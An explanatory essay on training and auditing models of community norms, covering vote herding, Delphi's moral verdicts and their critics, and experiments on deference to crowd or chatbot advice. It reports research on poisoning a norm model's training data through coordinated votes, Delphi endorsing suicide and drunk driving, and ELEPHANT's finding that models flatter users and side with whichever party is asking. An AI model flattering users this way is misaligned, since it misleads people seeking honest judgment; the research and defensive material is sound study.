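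Asking members whether they follow the crowd is unlikely to show whether they do, since Reddit users in one survey said social influence had little effect on their votes. The forum could instead hide scores and shuffle the order of replies in a random half of its threads for a few weeks. If the same kinds of reply do well in both halves, herding probably isn't distorting the pool much. Glenski and Weninger report earlier research in which random order gave the least biased ratings but showed readers a lot of uninteresting content. On a support forum, random order could also put a harmful reply at the top of an urgent thread, so moderators should leave those threads out of the test.

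### Whether coordinated accounts can shift the signal

If one random vote can move a score, a group that votes together can presumably move it further. Gerard and Volkova warn that coordinated engagement or vote manipulation could poison what DGRO learns, especially where a community has weak controls or a few people hold most of the power. Neither they nor the vote experiments measured how many accounts such manipulation would take. Glenski and Weninger's program cast more than 100,000 random votes, and they were confident that Reddit counted all of them, but that was over a decade ago and platforms' defences have probably changed since.

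Training can also prolong the effects of a short campaign. When a platform discovers false votes, it can remove them and correct the scores, but a model already trained on those votes will still reflect them until somebody retrains it. Subjects with few threads are the most exposed because there are fewer genuine replies to outweigh the false ones.

Signs of manipulation include a sudden burst of approval for one kind of reply, or groups of accounts that vote alike and do little else, but neither proves it. Members who have argued for months that the forum should stop praising restraint may organise to upvote replies that don't praise it. This is a legitimate way to change a norm, and a forum that treated every organised vote as an attack would protect whichever norm came first.

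As a precaution, the forum can wait before training on new votes so that moderators have time to find false ones. It can also train a second version without the suspicious accounts' votes and compare the two models' drafts. If the drafts barely differ, the forum may not need to decide which accounts were genuine. If they differ a lot, someone has to investigate, and the forum should keep a clean earlier version in case it needs to restore it.

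### What aggregation hides

Suppose every member votes sincerely and independently, and 70% prefer one kind of reply while 30% prefer another. A model that always outputs the majority's verdict describes the larger group correctly every time, but its output would be the same if the other 30% had never joined.

Siding with the majority is worse when the same people keep losing. Suppose 30% of members disagree with the majority on each of ten questions. If they are different members each time, a typical member loses about three times. If they are always the same people, such as those who have been in hospital, they lose all ten times. A test of how often the model predicts the majority view would give it a perfect score in both cases.

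DGRO has a version of this problem. If 70 of 100 stored replies in similar threads cluster tightly around one piece of advice and 30 around another that is far away in the embedding space, a draft in the middle of the first cluster scores about 0.70 and a draft in the middle of the second about 0.30. DGRO therefore marks the first draft as better. It would do the same if the split were 51 to 49, and because DPO receives only the order of the drafts, both splits would produce the same training pair.

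Averaging people's preferences may seem fairer, because the minority still influences the result. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) studied one such proposal for self-driving cars. It grew out of the Moral Machine project, which asked millions of people whom a car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The proposal represents each person's preferences as a vector, or arrow. An option scores higher the further it lies in the arrow's direction, and the car chooses the option that scores highest on the average of everyone's arrows.

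To see what happens to a minority, Feffer and colleagues considered two groups whose members all agree among themselves. The groups' arrows are some angle apart, and the wider the angle, the more often they disagree. The average arrow lies between the two but closer to the majority's. The minority's share of the disputes is then the angle from the majority's arrow to the average, divided by the angle between the two groups. For a minority of 30%, this gives:

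| Angle between the groups | Cases where they agree | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 67% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 150° | 17% | 13% |

The minority always gets less than 30%, and it loses the most when disagreement is greatest, which is probably when members care most about being heard.

This assumes that everyone reports honestly. If the groups misreport to get their way, the majority can always choose an arrow that cancels the minority's pull. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever the game has a stable outcome (a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, in which neither group gains by changing its report), the majority wins every dispute. For a 30% minority, such an outcome exists at any angle below about 155°, so every entry in the last column of the table would be zero. Feffer and colleagues also argue informally that this can happen without collusion within a group.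 Forum members who know that a model learns from their votes have a similar reason to vote strategically instead of honestly.

Other rules have drawbacks too. Taking the median of each component of the vectors removes the incentive to misreport, but in this model the majority wins every dispute even when everyone reports honestly. Picking one member at random and following her preferences would give the minority exactly 30% on average. Economists have called that approach "unattractive" because it leaves too much to chance. Feffer and colleagues suggest that people with conflicting values may need ways to deliberate as well as a better formula.

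The model is deliberately simple. Real communities contain more than two groups, and members of the same group differ. DGRO doesn't average preference vectors, so these percentages don't apply to it. The model is still useful to a deployer because it shows that the choice of rule determines how much a minority counts, even when the data are perfect.

### Another way to measure approval

A forum could look at how approval varies with the way people write, instead of asking a model for one best reply. Park, Li and colleagues (2024) did this in *VALUESCOPE* for 13 Reddit communities on gender, politics, science and finance. (Volkova co-authored both this paper and the one on DGRO.) They measured approval as upvotes minus downvotes and plotted it against scales such as how formal, sarcastic or supportive a comment is. The peak of the sarcasm curve, for example, shows the degree of sarcasm the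 community rewards most.

The researchers isolated one feature by having a language model rewrite comments so that only that feature changed, then used a second model to predict how the score would change. In their example, rewriting "ty!" as "thank you" raises formality from 0.2 to 0.4 and the predicted score from 2 to 5. The eating disorder forum could use the same method to remove mentions of a lowest weight from upvoted replies and see whether the predicted score falls. This would be a simple first test of whether members upvote these replies for the number or for the kindness around it.

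Park and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures behaviour only after the fact, whereas researchers can use surveys to ask people how they would react to alternatives. Original comments are spread unevenly along the scales (r/shittyaskscience is mostly sarcastic, for example), which is why the researchers needed rewrites. GPT-4 produced the training labels for most of the scales, and its agreement with human annotators was good but imperfect, with average F1 scores of 75 to 82 out of 100 across the topic groups.

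The method also has most of the earlier problems. The scores still come only from people who vote, and herding can still inflate them. Subtracting downvotes from upvotes hides disagreement, since 100 upvotes and 98 downvotes give the same score as two upvotes and no downvotes. A forum that uses the method should keep the two counts separate.

### What surveys, weights and splits can fix

A *stratified survey* is the most direct way to correct for missing members. The forum divides its membership into groups, such as regular voters, occasional posters and silent readers, takes a random sample from each, and weights each group by its true size. In the opening example, a survey of all 100 voters and 200 silent members would find 160 approvals out of 300, or 53%. Weighting the groups corrects the estimate to 40.4%. With 200 silent respondents, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points,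 which is easily small enough to reject the model's 80%.

But silent members may not answer surveys either, and those who do answer may not resemble the rest. People who left are even harder to reach, and contacting them about an eating disorder forum could be unwelcome. A survey also can't cover every situation the model will reply to. Hiring annotators, as Delphi's developers did, avoids some of these difficulties but replaces the members' views with the annotators'.

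Another option is to predict how quieter members would vote. In *Cura*, He, Gordon and colleagues (2023) built a system in which a community chooses whose taste should determine its feed, and a model estimates those people's votes from the votes of others. The chosen group can be a few editors, a panel of people with different interests, or the whole membership. On Reddit data, the model predicted individual votes with 82% accuracy, compared with 66% for the ordinary score. They report that it also worked for lurkers, whom they define as people who visit often but vote less. The model needs some history for each person, so it can't predict the votes of the 9,900 members in the example who have never voted. Whoever chooses the group also has a great deal of power over the result, and the same problem arises in choosing any review panel.

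The forum could also weight the training data, either by capping the influence of any one account or by making replies approved by under-represented members count for more in the density. A cap would reduce the dominance of heavy users and make some manipulation harder. But weighting can't make up for missing data. If nobody who has been in hospital ever upvoted a reply, the model will have no record of which replies those members accept, whatever the weights.

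If a minority did vote, the simplest remedy is to report the split. "70% of voters preferred this and 30% preferred that" keeps the disagreement visible, and a breakdown by group shows whether the same people are repeatedly outvoted. Very small groups may have to be merged because their figures could expose individuals. Readers may still follow the larger number, even if an average of opinions isn't a moral standard. A split is also hard to express in a drafted reply. The forum could show one draft from each side, but a newcomer who is about to binge may struggle to choose between them.

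Coggins and Steinert discuss the related idea of accepting only norms with overwhelming support. This protects a 49% minority from a 51% majority, but it also favours existing customs, including ones that members have good reason to abandon. Giving a small group extra weight has the opposite risk, because its preferred advice could be wrong for most of the people who receive it. The forum has to choose between these risks, and it can't do so by counting votes because the question is how much each vote should count.

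## Find where a prediction is being used as a verdict

However a forum counts its votes, a prediction about its members can turn into a ruling on what they should do when someone acts on the result. Delphi, a system that judged everyday conduct, is the best-documented case. Its developers put it online, changed within weeks how it presented its answers, and have since published replies to people who think they should never have built it.

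### What Delphi predicts

The Allen Institute for AI introduced the system in October 2021 with the paper *Delphi*, which opens with the question of what it would take to teach a machine to behave ethically. Broad rules are easy to state but hard to apply. Helping a friend is generally good, for example, but helping a friend spread fake news isn't. The developers therefore trained a language model on judgments of particular situations instead of giving it rules.

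In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues describe the training data as 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments, mostly from educated white workers in the US. They compiled these from existing datasets and converted them into questions and answers, partly by machine. For instance, they also turned the rule that it is kind to protect other people's feelings into the false statement that it is rude to do so, paired with the answer "no, it is kind". The 1.7 million judgments must therefore come from a smaller number of separate human decisions.

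*On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) points out that all of Delphi's source datasets took at least some of their situations from Reddit. Three drew largely or entirely on r/AmItheAsshole, a forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. But the judgments came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks. Delphi's "community" is therefore a pool of annotators who had no common forum and could not discuss one another's answers.

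Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi's predictions matched crowdworkers' judgments 92.8% of the time on examples held back from training. They asked three crowdworkers whether each of 1,000 answers was plausible and took the majority's view. Nautilus points out that "accuracy" in this sense means re-creating human morality, not identifying what is right.

### What happened when the public tried it

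On 14 October 2021 the lab also opened a website, Ask Delphi, where anyone could type in a situation and get a judgment. Metz (2021) reported in the New York Times article *Can a machine learn morality?* that the site had more than 3 million visits in its first few weeks.

Many visitors thought Delphi's answers surprisingly wise, but others got appalling ones. A software developer asked whether she should die so that she wouldn't burden her friends and family, and the answer was yes. IFLScience reported that Delphi rated being white as more acceptable than being Black, and that its answer to a question about committing genocide "if it makes everybody happy" was "you should". Dazed got the answer that drinking a few beers while driving is acceptable because it hurts no one.

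Some of these answers were probably bad predictions. When the psychologist Joseph Austerweil asked whether he should kill one person to save 100 others, the answer was yes, but it changed to no when he raised the number to 101. Hardly anyone holds both views, so a model that predicted people better would not have given both answers.

Better prediction wouldn't have fixed Delphi's answers about abortion. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, note that an early version responded to "Aborting a baby" with "It's murder", while version 1.0.4 responded with "It's acceptable". They cite a 2021 poll in which 59% of Americans wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases and 39% wanted it illegal in all or most cases. Neither answer represents both groups. The answer changed after the developers updated the software, though public opinion hadn't reversed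 between the two versions.

Part of the trouble was how the site presented its answers. Three days after the launch, Downes (2021) quoted the developers' description of the system as "a computational model for descriptive ethics" in *Ask Delphi*. But Metz reports that someone who asked whether to have an abortion would read "Delphi says: you should."

The Verge's *The AI oracle of Delphi uses the problems of Reddit* (2021) described Delphi's answers as dubious moral advice. According to GeekWire, the presentation led many people outside AI research to assume that the system was meant to replace humans in judging right and wrong. Yejin Choi, who led the project, called this response irrational. The assumption seems natural enough, since the website was named after an oracle and used the phrase "you should".

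The developers then changed the site to describe Delphi as "a research prototype designed to model people's moral judgments" and replaced "Delphi says" with "Delphi speculates". A disclaimer warned that the outputs could be offensive or harmful and that people shouldn't use them for advice. Dazed reported that visitors also had to tick boxes to confirm that they understood the system's limits. Carnegie Council objected that ordinary users, who weren't trying to break the system, might miss its flaws and grant it some moral authority anyway. Experiments are needed to test whether such warnings change what people do.

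The new wording corrected the wrong thing, even if everyone read it. "Delphi speculates: you should" expresses doubt about whether the advice is right, but it is still advice. The reader needed to know whose judgment the system was predicting and how many of those people agreed. "Most of the US crowdworkers we asked would probably approve" would have given her both, and it could have been stated with full confidence.

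### The case against predicting verdicts at all

Most public criticism was about particular answers, which the developers could try to fix, but Talat and colleagues objected to the task itself. Their several arguments are easy to confuse but need different responses.

Talat and colleagues argue that issuing a moral judgment is already prescriptive. Calling an action wrong ranks it below the alternatives, so on this view a system that does this creates and reinforces norms whatever its developers intend. They add that a project in descriptive ethics would normally have to show how it improves on surveys, ethnography and behavioural experiments. Such a project would also include disagreement among annotators in what it describes, whereas a system that has to return one verdict can do little with disagreement except remove it.

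The data make the verdicts even harder to interpret. Delphi answered "you shouldn't" both to drinking coffee while pregnant and to drinking coffee as a Mormon, although the first is a question of health and the second of religious rules. It called drinking soy milk with a soy allergy "bad", which is true but isn't a moral criticism. Fraser and colleagues tested 16 descriptions of merely unconventional behaviour, such as putting ketchup on a chicken Caesar salad. People in an earlier study had given these an average wrongness rating of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but Delphi called 11 of them wrong.

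The second argument is that treating the average moral judgment as correct is a category error. When visitors to a country fair guessed the weight of an ox, the mean of their guesses was very close to the true weight. Talat and colleagues say that moral questions have no single answer that can be checked in this way. They point to discrimination against Roma people, which a majority supports in some parts of Europe. A model trained on a representative sample there could predict the majority's view perfectly and so produce judgments in favor of the discrimination.

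This argument doesn't depend on whether moral questions have right answers. Averaging guesses of the ox's weight works because some people guess too high and others too low. If everyone had guessed 50 kilograms too high, the average would have been 50 kilograms too high. A prejudice that most annotators share is an error of this kind, and asking more annotators doesn't remove it. The average can still be useful evidence when people judge independently and know the subject, but someone has to show that they do.

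Talat and colleagues also argue that nobody is accountable for Delphi's verdict. A crowdworker who calls an action wrong can, in principle, explain why. Delphi uses thousands of such answers to produce a verdict on a case that none of the workers has seen, without their knowledge. The result sounds like public opinion, but no particular person or organisation holds the view.

A deployer can repair part of this by naming someone responsible for the system's decisions. Talat told Metz that there are always people directing and using such machines, so there is usually someone to name. But that person can't get a reason for a decision from the model. If a forum member asks why her post is wrong, answering "our annotators would probably have said so" explains the prediction but doesn't justify the judgment that the post is wrong.

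Talat and colleagues' last argument is that automated verdicts close off debate. Moral views have changed because people challenged what others accepted, as happened with slavery and the treatment of gay people. A verdict from a model trained on existing judgments rests on the majority's view but gives no one a chance to change that view, which they call "populism without democracy".

This seems overstated as a description of the Delphi website, which provoked a great deal of argument about morality, much of it from people who thought the answers were terrible. The worry has more force when the prediction is built into another system. Talat and colleagues imagine moral predictions buried under several layers of software in an autonomous machine, where the people affected would find it hard to contest them. A member who doesn't know about a score can't dispute it the way she could dispute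 a visible "It's wrong".

All of these objections would remain if the 92.8% rose to 100%, which is why Talat and colleagues call such models "unsafe at any accuracy". They prefer direct safety measures, which they compare to seat belts that protect passengers without understanding ethics. Their arguments show that accuracy can't justify using predictions as verdicts, but not that every use is unsafe. A sociologist who used Delphi to study annotators' prejudices would want it to reproduce those prejudices accurately, and Talat and colleagues themselves accept that a representative corpus might be useful for descriptive work.

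### What the developers say in reply

Jiang and colleagues say they designed Delphi to predict people's judgments, not to prescribe a "moral truth", and released the data without necessarily endorsing its contents. They write that Delphi "certainly is not ready" to be an authoritative guide to everyday decisions. They think theorists and society should debate whether a better system should ever give people ethical advice.

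Jiang and colleagues also defend learning from examples. A developer who starts from general principles has to choose them, so her own values strongly influence the result. Starting from many people's judgments of simple situations reduces her influence, though Jiang and colleagues accept that it doesn't eliminate it. They trace the approach to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 finding the patterns in people's moral views by studying their judgments of many cases.

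Rawls later changed the method to "work from both ends". Principles of justice can correct common judgments, and those judgments can show that a principle needs revising. Philosophers call this *reflective equilibrium*. Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi covers only the part that starts from judgments, and they experiment with adding principles.

To reply this way is to concede most of the argument about averages. If principles of justice must correct common judgments, the output of a model trained only on those judgments has no moral standing until someone has corrected it. Delphi's developers and critics seem to disagree less about this than about whether it is worth building the uncorrected part first.

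The claim that Delphi only predicts is harder to accept because Jiang and colleagues don't always evaluate it as a predictor. In one test, they combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 identities to produce statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted any disagreement from Delphi as evidence of bias, and it disagreed with 1.3% of the statements.

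If Delphi only predicted annotators' views, denying someone a right would be a mistake only if the annotators would have affirmed that right. The test instead compares Delphi's output with a moral standard that its developers endorse. That is sensible for a system people may rely on, but it treats the output as more than a description of annotators' views. The failure rate fell to 0.2% when the statements said that people "should have" each right, perhaps because "have the right" can also be read as a claim about how the world is now.

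### Separating content, form and use

Much of the dispute is easier to settle if one asks what an output predicts, how it is worded, and what happens because of it.

The *content* is what the training labels recorded. For Delphi, this is roughly how certain US crowdworkers would judge a short description. In one of its training formats, the label was supposed to show whether "general society" agrees with a statement, which the data could not show. An auditor who finds a phrase like that should replace it with a description of the people who supplied the labels.

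The *form* is the wording used to present the prediction. The same model, with the same numbers, can produce "Most of these annotators call this wrong" or "It's wrong." For some of Delphi's data, the annotators hadn't written the verdicts. The developers took a label such as "negative" and drew the accompanying text from a list of phrases they had prepared. They could have written phrases that attributed the judgment to the annotators.

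The *use* is what a person or a program does next, and the form doesn't determine it:

| What the system outputs | What happens next | Role of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| "It's wrong" | A researcher compares it with the annotators' labels | Report |
| "Most of these annotators call this wrong" | A member reads it and decides whether to post | Report, or advice if she treats it as a reason |
| "Most of these annotators call this wrong" | The platform hides her post | Enforcement |
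| A score that nobody reads | A text generator discards the sentence | Enforcement |

The top row counts against Talat and colleagues' claim that providing an ethical judgment is normative "regardless of context". An interpreter who translates a witness's words as "what he did was wrong" isn't condemning anyone, and neither is a researcher who prints Delphi's output in an appendix. Whether the sentence is a prescription depends on context. But Ask Delphi provided very little context to suggest that its replies weren't prescriptions. A member of the public typed in her own problem and received a reply addressed to her.

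The bottom row is a problem for the developers. Jiang and colleagues used Delphi to guide a program that writes five-sentence stories. The program proposed several possible sentences, and Delphi scored them to identify the most morally positive. Human raters scored the resulting stories 12.1% to 30.5% higher for prosocial content than those from the strongest alternatives, with no loss in language quality. Delphi's predictions determined what the program wrote, even though nobody involved had to claim that Delphi was right about morality.

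This arrangement is harmless in a test of short stories. On the eating disorder forum, it would decide which replies a newcomer could receive, even if the model were documented as purely descriptive.

Careful wording doesn't supply the missing premise either. Fraser and colleagues ask what a machine should do when 70% of annotators think an action is right and 30% think it is wrong. The split is more informative than a bare verdict, but it doesn't determine what the machine should do. They mention the Moral Machine project, in which most participants preferred that a self-driving car hit overweight people rather than athletes. That preference would be a terrible rule for a car, even if the project described it accurately.

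### Why a community's norms can still be a sensible target

A model should sometimes learn from what a community accepts, and *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo et al., 2024) helps explain why. Leibo and colleagues start from the observation that people behave differently with friends, with family and at the office. What is appropriate for an AI system also depends on the setting. A joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant could be badly out of place coming from a customer-service bot. Since people decide whether an AI system has behaved appropriately, Leibo and colleagues argue that developers need to understand how people make such decisions, and why the standards vary between settings and change over time.

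On this view, a developer can build something useful without settling which moral theory is true. The members of the eating disorder forum may never agree on whether anyone should diet, but they can still agree that posts about body weight need a warning line. A model that leaves the line out will annoy or upset them whichever moral theory is correct.

A general-purpose model that ignored the forum's norms would still have its own habits of tone, caution and advice, which come from its training data and the preferences of the company that built it. Those habits might be safer for someone about to binge, but they might also be so formal that she stops reading. The forum is therefore choosing between two sets of norms, and its members at least have some claim to set the customs of their own forum.

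The argument works best for conventions such as the warning line. A theory of appropriateness can also explain why members of some forum welcome tips on fasting, but a deployer who wants to rely on their judgment still has to show that their judgment is good.

Learning a norm also differs from taking part in one. If members change their minds about a custom after an argument, a trained model keeps applying the old version until somebody retrains it. This is a practical form of the worry about debate, and it applies even to trivial customs.

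### Verdict wording

An auditor can start with the text people see, by copying out a hundred outputs without the surrounding page and asking someone unfamiliar with the system whose judgment each one expresses. If that person can't tell, the output is worded as a verdict, even if the documentation describes it as a prediction.

The auditor should look for imperatives, coloured labels, ticks and crosses, and names that suggest wisdom or authority, as well as the words "should" and "wrong". The draft that invited the newcomer to pause, breathe and check what she needed contains neither word, but it tells her what to do. Delphi's interface returned a category as well as a sentence, so rewriting only the sentence would have left the category to be read as a verdict.

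Another sign is that the system gives verdicts without asking questions. The philosopher Patricia Churchland tried Delphi and was somewhat impressed, but said a human ethicist would ask for more information before making such pronouncements. A system that judges a one-line description without asking who was involved or what happened before treats the description as the whole case. Talat and colleagues cite research in which people chose differently when they faced a moral dilemma in virtual reality than when they read it as text. A verdict on the text may therefore not even predict what the same people would say about the real situation.

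### Use as a training target

A norm model can also become an authority for another model, as when DGRO uses acceptance density to train a generator. When a member reads the generator's draft, nothing on her screen shows that a prediction about other members shaped it.

The evidence is usually in the training files. Preference datasets commonly have one field for the chosen reply and another for the rejected one, and the auditor should ask how the replies were sorted. She should also ask how the values were set in any field called "reward", "quality" or "harm". If a norm model did either job, its predictions are being used as instructions. Jiang and colleagues report that others have used Delphi to steer agents away from harmful actions in text-based games and to make chatbots safer. These may well be good uses, but in each the developers have decided that the annotators' disapproval is a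 reason for the system to act differently.

A model's predictions can also enter its training data through annotators who are asked to check them. To improve Delphi, Jiang and colleagues took 78,131 questions that visitors had typed into the website and showed them to annotators along with Delphi's answers. At least three annotators reviewed each question, and they corrected an answer if they rated it incorrect. Delphi's answer stands unless someone objects, and an annotator who is tired or unsure will probably leave it alone. The new data may therefore match the old model's answers more closely than the annotators' own views do.

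To check for this, the auditor can ask people who haven't seen the model's answers to label a few hundred of the same questions. If they disagree with the model on 20% of the questions, while annotators who saw its answers changed only 5% of them, the procedure has recorded many of the model's guesses as human judgments.

### Use as the answer key

Developers also use community verdicts to grade other models. r/AmItheAsshole is attractive because it has a huge number of detailed personal conflicts, each with a verdict. The forum's official verdict follows the comment with the most upvotes, so anything that distorts the vote count can also distort the verdict.

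*ELEPHANT* (Cheng et al., 2025) uses r/AmItheAsshole to measure *social sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to protect a user's flattering self-image. The paper tests 11 models on requests for advice and on forum posts that it describes as showing clear wrongdoing by the user. On average, the models protected the user's self-image 45 percentage points more than human respondents did. For the forum posts, the paper relies on the forum's verdict to identify the user as the wrongdoer, so a model counts as sycophantic if it sides with a user the voters judged to be wrong.

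For this purpose, the forum's verdict is probably a reasonable guide. When nearly everyone blames the writer after reading only her side, she has most likely done something wrong. The verdict is much weaker evidence when voters are divided or when the conflict depends on customs that differ between countries. A model that disagrees with the forum about how much adult children owe their parents may reflect another culture's view.

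*ELEPHANT* also includes a test that needs no answer key. The researchers presented the same moral conflict from each side, and in 48% of cases the models supported whichever side the user had taken. Telling both people they are in the right is inconsistent, whichever of them the forum would blame. A developer who can design a test like this doesn't need to treat any community as the judge.

A high score against a forum's verdicts is also easy to mistake for good moral judgment. Suppose voters split 70 to 30 on each of 100 conflicts, and the benchmark records only the majority's verdict. A model that always predicts the majority scores 100%, while a randomly chosen voter scores 70% on average. The model scores higher because it predicts which side is larger, which doesn't show that its moral judgment is better than the voters'.

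The auditor should check how the report words its results. If it calls disagreement with the forum an "error" or agreement "moral accuracy", it is treating a description of the forum's judgments as a moral standard. She should ask how the votes split on each item and whether the developers removed the divided cases. She can then rewrite the headline result as "agreed with the majority of r/AmItheAsshole voters in 85% of cases" and ask whether anyone still wants to choose a model on that basis.

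### Automatic enforcement

A score has the most direct effect when it triggers an action. To test whether what Delphi had learned would transfer to a related task, Jiang and colleagues trained it further to detect hate speech, using 100 examples from each of two benchmarks. It outperformed their best baselines by 4.05% and 5.81%. On a platform, though, a detector like this is usually connected to a rule that hides a post, delays it or sends it to a moderator.

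An auditor can find such rules by searching the code for thresholds and tracing what happens to an item on either side of each one. Most importantly, the auditor should check whether a person makes a decision before the author is affected. If so, the auditor should check whether that person sees the post itself or only the score, and how often she overrules the model. If a moderator has never overruled it, the model may be excellent, or she may have stopped checking its output. The auditor should also read the notice sent to the author. "Your post breaks our rules" is false if no rule covers the post and the model only predicted that members wouldn't like it.

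Suppose the forum receives 10,000 posts a week and acts automatically on the predictions of a model that matches its annotators 92.8% of the time. If that rate holds for the forum's posts, about 720 decisions a week will differ from the annotators', and the forum will need a way to find and correct them.

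## Test whether people defer to the model and whether disclosure changes that

When a member reads a model's prediction and then makes her own decision, the model affects the outcome only if she defers to it. On a platform that hides posts automatically, the model affects the outcome whether or not anyone trusts it. A deployer can measure how often members defer and whether a disclosure label makes them defer less often.

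### What seeing the split does

The most relevant experiment used real votes from r/AmItheAsshole. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) collected 135 dilemmas and 54,827 verdicts from the forum. They then recruited 2,159 people online and gave each two dilemmas. Participants decided whether the writer was at fault and rated how sure they were, looked at some information, then answered both questions again.

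The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups, none of which saw any arguments. One group saw how the forum's verdicts split. Another saw a language model's estimate of how many commenters on each side sounded certain. A third group saw both, and the control group labelled the dilemma's topic instead.

Chen and colleagues counted a judgment as weakened if the participant changed her verdict or became less sure of it, and as strengthened if she kept her verdict and became surer.

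| What participants saw | Weakened | Strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the forum's views | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| How certain each side sounded | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| How the verdicts split | 15.9% | 25.9% |
| Both | 12.1% | 20.9% |

The last column leaves out judgments that started at the highest level of confidence, since they couldn't get any stronger, so its figures aren't comparable with those in the middle column.

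Seeing how strangers had voted tripled both the share of judgments that weakened and the share that strengthened. Many participants became surer of a verdict without hearing any new reason for it. A deployer who counts only changes of mind would miss this increase in confidence.

Participants who learned that most of the forum disagreed with them weakened their verdict 27.3% of the time, compared with 7.9% for those who learned that most agreed. The researchers couldn't assign people to the minority, and people with unusual verdicts may have been less committed to them from the start. However, after the researchers adjusted for initial confidence, participants were still more likely to weaken their verdict when a larger share of the forum disagreed.

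Chen and colleagues suggest that confident allies may help people in a minority resist pressure from the majority, but their evidence is thin. When participants saw both kinds of information, those in the minority weakened 18.1% of the time if their own side sounded at least as certain as the other, and 20.3% of the time if it sounded less certain. That difference wasn't statistically significant. The corresponding figures for people in the majority were 4.0% and 11.7%, so confident allies mainly seem to have reassured the majority.

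The experiment has two limits that matter to a deployer. Participants saw real human votes, not a model's output, and they might trust a prediction more or less than a count of votes. The dilemmas also had no agreed answers, so nobody can tell whether the participants' judgments got better or worse.

The size of the effect may not carry over to a particular forum either. The researchers deliberately chose many divided cases, and in 105 of the 135 dilemmas the smaller side had at least 30% of the verdicts. Participants judged strangers' conflicts using other strangers' opinions, and some objected that Reddit doesn't represent the public. Members of an eating disorder forum have much more reason to care what other members think, so they may defer more.

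### Inferring right from common

Earlier work in psychology helps explain why a bare percentage can change a moral judgment. In 2018, Lindström and colleagues proposed that people use a "common is moral" heuristic, treating the frequency of a behaviour as a sign of whether it is moral. They found that people judged both generous and selfish behaviour more moral when it was common than when it was rare.

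Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024), in *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, describe that work and extend it with six studies of 2,671 people. They asked participants about a behaviour, told them that either 20% or 80% of people did it, and asked again. Participants rated the behaviour as more moral after hearing 80% and less moral after hearing 20%, and the 80% figure had the larger effect. They changed their beliefs about what other people consider moral more readily than their own moral beliefs.

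Participants also changed their views more about fairness and conventions than about harm or personal preferences. This is mildly reassuring for the forum, because it suggests that a prediction would influence whether a member adds a warning line more than whether she thinks it's acceptable to endanger someone. But Chen and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the severity of a dilemma and how often judgments changed. That analysis was exploratory and some of its groups were small, so severity may still matter. The forum should therefore test the kinds of question its own model will answer.

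Official rules can have a similar effect. In Huang's *Law's Halo and the Moral Machine* (2019), 952 US adults read about a driverless car that swerves into a ditch to avoid two cyclists, seriously injuring its passenger. Some participants read that the law required such cars to minimise casualties, others that it required them to protect their passengers first, and a third group that the law did not address the issue.

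| Law in the story | Sacrifice prohibited | Sacrifice permissible | Sacrifice required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect passengers | 16.4% | 53.1% | 30.6% |
| Minimise casualties | 9.1% | 45.9% | 45.0% |
| No law | 8.1% | 57.1% | 34.8% |

The question was about morality, and the car did the same thing in every version. The share of people who called the sacrifice morally required was still 14 percentage points higher when the law favoured it than when the law opposed it. Participants had just answered a comprehension question about the law, and Huang notes that some may have thought the researcher wanted them to consider it.

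A notice that a post "breaks our rules" has some of the authority of law, even though a forum's model isn't law. If the notice is actually based on a prediction about votes, members may think worse of the post because they believe a rule forbids it.

### When the adviser is a chatbot

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) tested whether people discount moral advice when they know it came from a machine, using a dilemma about killing one person to save five. They first asked ChatGPT essentially the same question several times and got answers on both sides. Participants then read one of these answers, attributed either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor", before judging the dilemma themselves.

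The advice changed people's judgments under both labels. When the choice was whether to push a stranger off a bridge, it reversed the majority's view. The label had no detectable effect when the choice was whether to switch a trolley to another track. In the bridge version, the advice seems to have had somewhat less effect when it was labelled as ChatGPT's, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054). Naming the chatbot may therefore have helped a little in one version, but it didn't stop people from following the advice.

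Participants were also poor judges of their own deference. Eighty percent said they would have reached the same judgment without the advice, but the judgments they said they would have made still differed depending on which advice they had read. Only 67% thought other participants would have been unaffected by the advice. If a deployer asks users whether the model influenced them, they will probably say no, whether or not it did.

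The main results come from 767 of the 1,851 people recruited. Krügel and colleagues excluded, as planned in advance, anyone who couldn't correctly identify both the adviser and its advice afterwards. This makes sense for testing whether knowing the source protects people, but for a deployer the 59% who failed are part of the result, because a label can't help people who don't take it in.

*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two further studies with 1,925 people in total. ChatGPT's advice had about as much influence on decisions as an expert's, although some decisions didn't change, particularly those based on negative emotions. People who were more afraid of being wrong were more likely to follow either adviser, and this tendency was unrelated to their trust in AI. A survey of trust in AI could therefore miss the members most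 likely to defer.

### Why good ratings don't settle it

Several studies have found that people rate moral advice from language models highly. In Dillion, Mondal and colleagues' *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas.

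The raters didn't know who had written the advice, and their high ratings don't show that they would follow it or that it was sound. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) also found that people who didn't know the source preferred GPT-4's moral evaluations to those of humans. But the human answers came from undergraduates, and a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference to style. A norm model that writes in a forum's own voice has an obvious advantage in style, even if its advice is poor.

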